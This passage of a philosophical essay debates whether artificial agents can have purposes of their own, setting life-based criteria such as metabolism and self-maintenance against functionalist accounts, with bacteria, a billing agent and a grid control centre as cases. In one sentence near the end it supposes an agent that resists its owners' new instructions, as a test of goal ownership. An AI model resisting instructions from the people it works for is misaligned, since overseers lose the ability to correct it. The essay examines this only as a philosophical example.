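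The dispute about machine consciousness is similar. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more life-like. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt any limit on what conscious systems could be made of. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base so much of it on the theory that brains work by prediction. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*,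 complains that it is not always clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Defenders of the life-based criterion can say fairly precisely which property machines lack, but their account of why it matters for purpose is disputed.

### Generalising from the agents we know

*Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (Meincke, 2018) examines the claim that robots cannot be agents because agency essentially requires metabolism. Anne Sophie Meincke agrees that this claim points to important differences between organisms and existing robots, but considers it too strong. It relies on a step from "agency-as-we-know-it to agency-as-it-could-be", which Meincke thinks has neither an empirical nor a conceptual justification. Meincke makes this criticism from within the biological approach to agency, and has since developed a theory in which agency and free will are biological functions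 that humans share with other organisms.

The evidence is weak because, as far as anyone knows, all of the well over a million species biologists have described descend from a common ancestor. For features inherited from that ancestor, they are closer to one observation than to a million. For example, they all build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, but nobody concludes that having a purpose requires left-handed amino acids.

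The concept of agency does not supply the missing step either. People can follow a film about a robot that wants to get home without supposing that the robot has a metabolism. Defenders of life-based criteria who call this a loose use of "want" need an argument for that claim.

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) offer a more substantial reason for linking agency with metabolism. They argue that in the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the environment are two aspects of one organisation. Such an organism senses and moves through the same kinds of material change that maintain it internally. In their account, the two aspects become distinguishable only later in evolution, in a trend related to increasing size. This may well explain how agency began. But if evolution could partly separate action from metabolism, we cannot infer from the early history of agency how far the separation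 could go.

A defender can reply to Meincke that the criterion rests on the argument that self-maintenance gives rise to norms, not on a generalisation from organisms, which are only the familiar examples. The reply is sound, but that argument supports requiring self-maintenance, not metabolism in particular. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and allow agents whose basic processes are not chemical. Meincke's criticism therefore succeeds against the claim that agency needs metabolism but does not apply to their definition.

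Wolfe (2014), in *Holism, Organicism and the Risk of Biochauvinism*, traces this way of thinking to vitalism, the doctrine that a special force animates living things. Wolfe takes the word "biochauvinism" from Di Paolo, who did not define it, and uses it for vitalism's present-day successor. Biochauvinists do not believe in a vital force, but they still hold that living beings differ in kind from tables, chairs and protons.

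Wolfe particularly distrusts lists of properties that are supposed to set life apart, such as self-repair and self-regulation. Whatever property one theorist lists, another will find it in something lifeless or build a machine that has it. For example, if one theorist is impressed by the equilibrium of a termite mound, another may point out a similar equilibrium in a storm or a traffic jam.

The comparison with vitalism is less damaging than it sounds. The vital force was a poor explanation because nobody could detect it or say what it did, whereas a biochemist can check whether an enzyme breaks down outside the cell. Wolfe recognises this difference and largely exempts Moreno and Mossio's work on biological organisation, reserving his harsher criticism for Varela's and Thompson's appeals to an inner self.

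Wolfe also objects to the opposite extreme, which he illustrates with the functionalist Hilary Putnam's remark that "we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". He would accept a little biochauvinism if it means paying attention to how living matter is organised. Biologists can do that without denying that other things have purposes.

### One rule for organisms and another for machines

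A critic can look for a double standard by taking each reason for excluding the trained agent and applying it to the bacterium.

One common reason for denying that machines have genuine purposes is that people designed them. Soto and Sonnenschein argue that the apparent agency of machines comes from the people who made them, whereas organisms are the product of a long history of reproduction. But an organism can have both kinds of origin. In 2010, chemists at Emory University reprogrammed *E. coli* to seek out the weedkiller atrazine and break it down. The bacteria came from an unbroken line of earlier bacteria, but people chose their new target.

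If a machine's purpose is derived because humans designed it, then an engineered bacterium's pursuit of atrazine should be derived too. A defender of life-based criteria can consistently accept this, and say that seeking atrazine is only the chemists' purpose unless it helps to maintain the cell, while swimming towards sugar is still the bacterium's own. This is a reasonable verdict, but it depends on whether the behaviour helps to maintain the cell, not on who designed it.

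A second reason is that the agent relies on electricity from outside. But the bacterium also relies on sugar that it did not make, so needing an external supply cannot be the relevant difference. *Every body's gotta eat* considers a harder case, the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the network at 400 kilovolts by adjusting prices and calling on reserves such as a hydroelectric station in Snowdonia. Like a bacterium, it has to do its work to keep running, because it also uses electricity. If it failed to maintain the supply for long enough, its backup generators would run out and it would stop.

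According to the thesis, the difference lies in what happens after the supply fails. Like any computer, the control centre would survive a blackout intact, but a starved bacterium would not. However, laboratories keep *E. coli* frozen at −80 °C for years, with practically no metabolism, and then revive it, so a cell's parts depend on its activity only in conditions where they would otherwise break down. Under normal operating conditions, only the bacterium has to rebuild itself. The comparison therefore supports the defender, although not for the reason people usually give.

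Defenders might also object that the agent's goals are fixed. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". But *E. coli* has even less freedom than the billing agent, as Adler's galactose mutants showed, so if rigid goals disqualify a system, the bacterium is excluded before the agent. Formosa and colleagues also require critical self-reflection for full autonomy, which no bacterium has. Their standards may suit comparisons of AI systems with people, but a defender who wants to include bacteria cannot use them.

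Enactive writers also claim that an organism evaluates its situation, which a mere mechanism does not. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands reply in *Strange (mental) machines* that nobody has yet explained how a simple organism does this. If the cell evaluates one physical change by means of a second, it seems that something must evaluate the second, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism can evaluate by itself, then being a blind mechanism is no reason to exclude a machine.

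The defender's best answer is probably to accept that the mechanism is blind and say that it evaluates the cell's states because it helps keep the cell within its own limits. But evaluation then depends on self-maintenance, so it is not a separate reason for treating the bacterium and the agent differently. A defender who relies on self-maintenance alone can apply the same test to both systems. The double standard comes from adding requirements about design, power supply or fixed goals that the bacterium would also fail.

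### The counter-charge of liberalism

Defenders can reply that their critics make the opposite mistake and find purposes where there are none. *Every body's gotta eat* develops this reply through the work of the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, who held that every machine performs an act of selection as it settles into equilibrium. For Ashby, a pendulum coming to rest and an organism adapting to a new environment differ only in complexity. The thesis argues that if agency is nothing more than this kind of control, it is "either everywhere, or nowhere at all".

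Most functionalists can exclude the pendulum, because it has no other way to reach its resting point if something blocks its swing. The grid's control centre is much harder to exclude, because it can forecast demand and bring in another power station if one fails. Yet it seems strange to say that maintaining 400 kilovolts is the control centre's own purpose, when it does so only because the country needs electricity.

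A functionalist could set a stricter standard by requiring a system to change course when an outcome loses its value, to plan, or to act on beliefs. These requirements would exclude simple controllers, but also bacteria. A note in Di Paolo's *Extended Life* makes a similar accusation against the extended mind hypothesis, the view that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. Supporters of the hypothesis ask whether we would call a process mental if it took place inside a human head. The note calls this test human-chauvinist at the level of function, because it accepts new materials but still takes human abilities as the model. A functionalist definition can therefore wrongly include control centres or wrongly exclude bacteria, depending on which abilities it requires.

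Liberalism is a greater danger than chauvinism when the question is whether a goal is the system's *own*. Some functionalists may reply that the distinction between intrinsic and derived purpose does not matter. That position is coherent, but it dismisses the question without showing that the goal is the system's own.

Others could define ownership of a goal by its causal role, saying that a goal belongs to a system if the system keeps pursuing it after the system's owners change their minds. The billing agent's goal fails this test. An agent that resisted new instructions would pass, but so would a thermostat with a jammed dial, which keeps heating the house to 20 degrees whatever the householder wants. The functionalist might add that the system must use the goal to assess and revise its other goals. That would exclude the thermostat, but probably the bacterium as well.

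The life-based criterion can also become too liberal. Schwitzgebel suggests that even a desktop computer might count as minimally autopoietic, because it draws power from its surroundings, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes causes its owner to replace a part. Defenders can exclude the computer by requiring that a system rebuild its own working parts. But if they relax that requirement so that habits and chess clubs count as having purposes of their own, it becomes harder to exclude a company together with its computers.

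Unusual cases alone will not settle the matter, because people who accept a theory often accept its odd results too. McShea and Babcock accept that a ball rolling into a bowl is goal-directed, and Soto and Sonnenschein accept that no machine has agency. Someone who finds either result absurd still has to explain what makes a purpose a system's own. The life-based criterion offers an explanation that covers the bacterium and excludes the jammed thermostat, though it may be too narrow. Functionalists have not yet found a causal role that does both.
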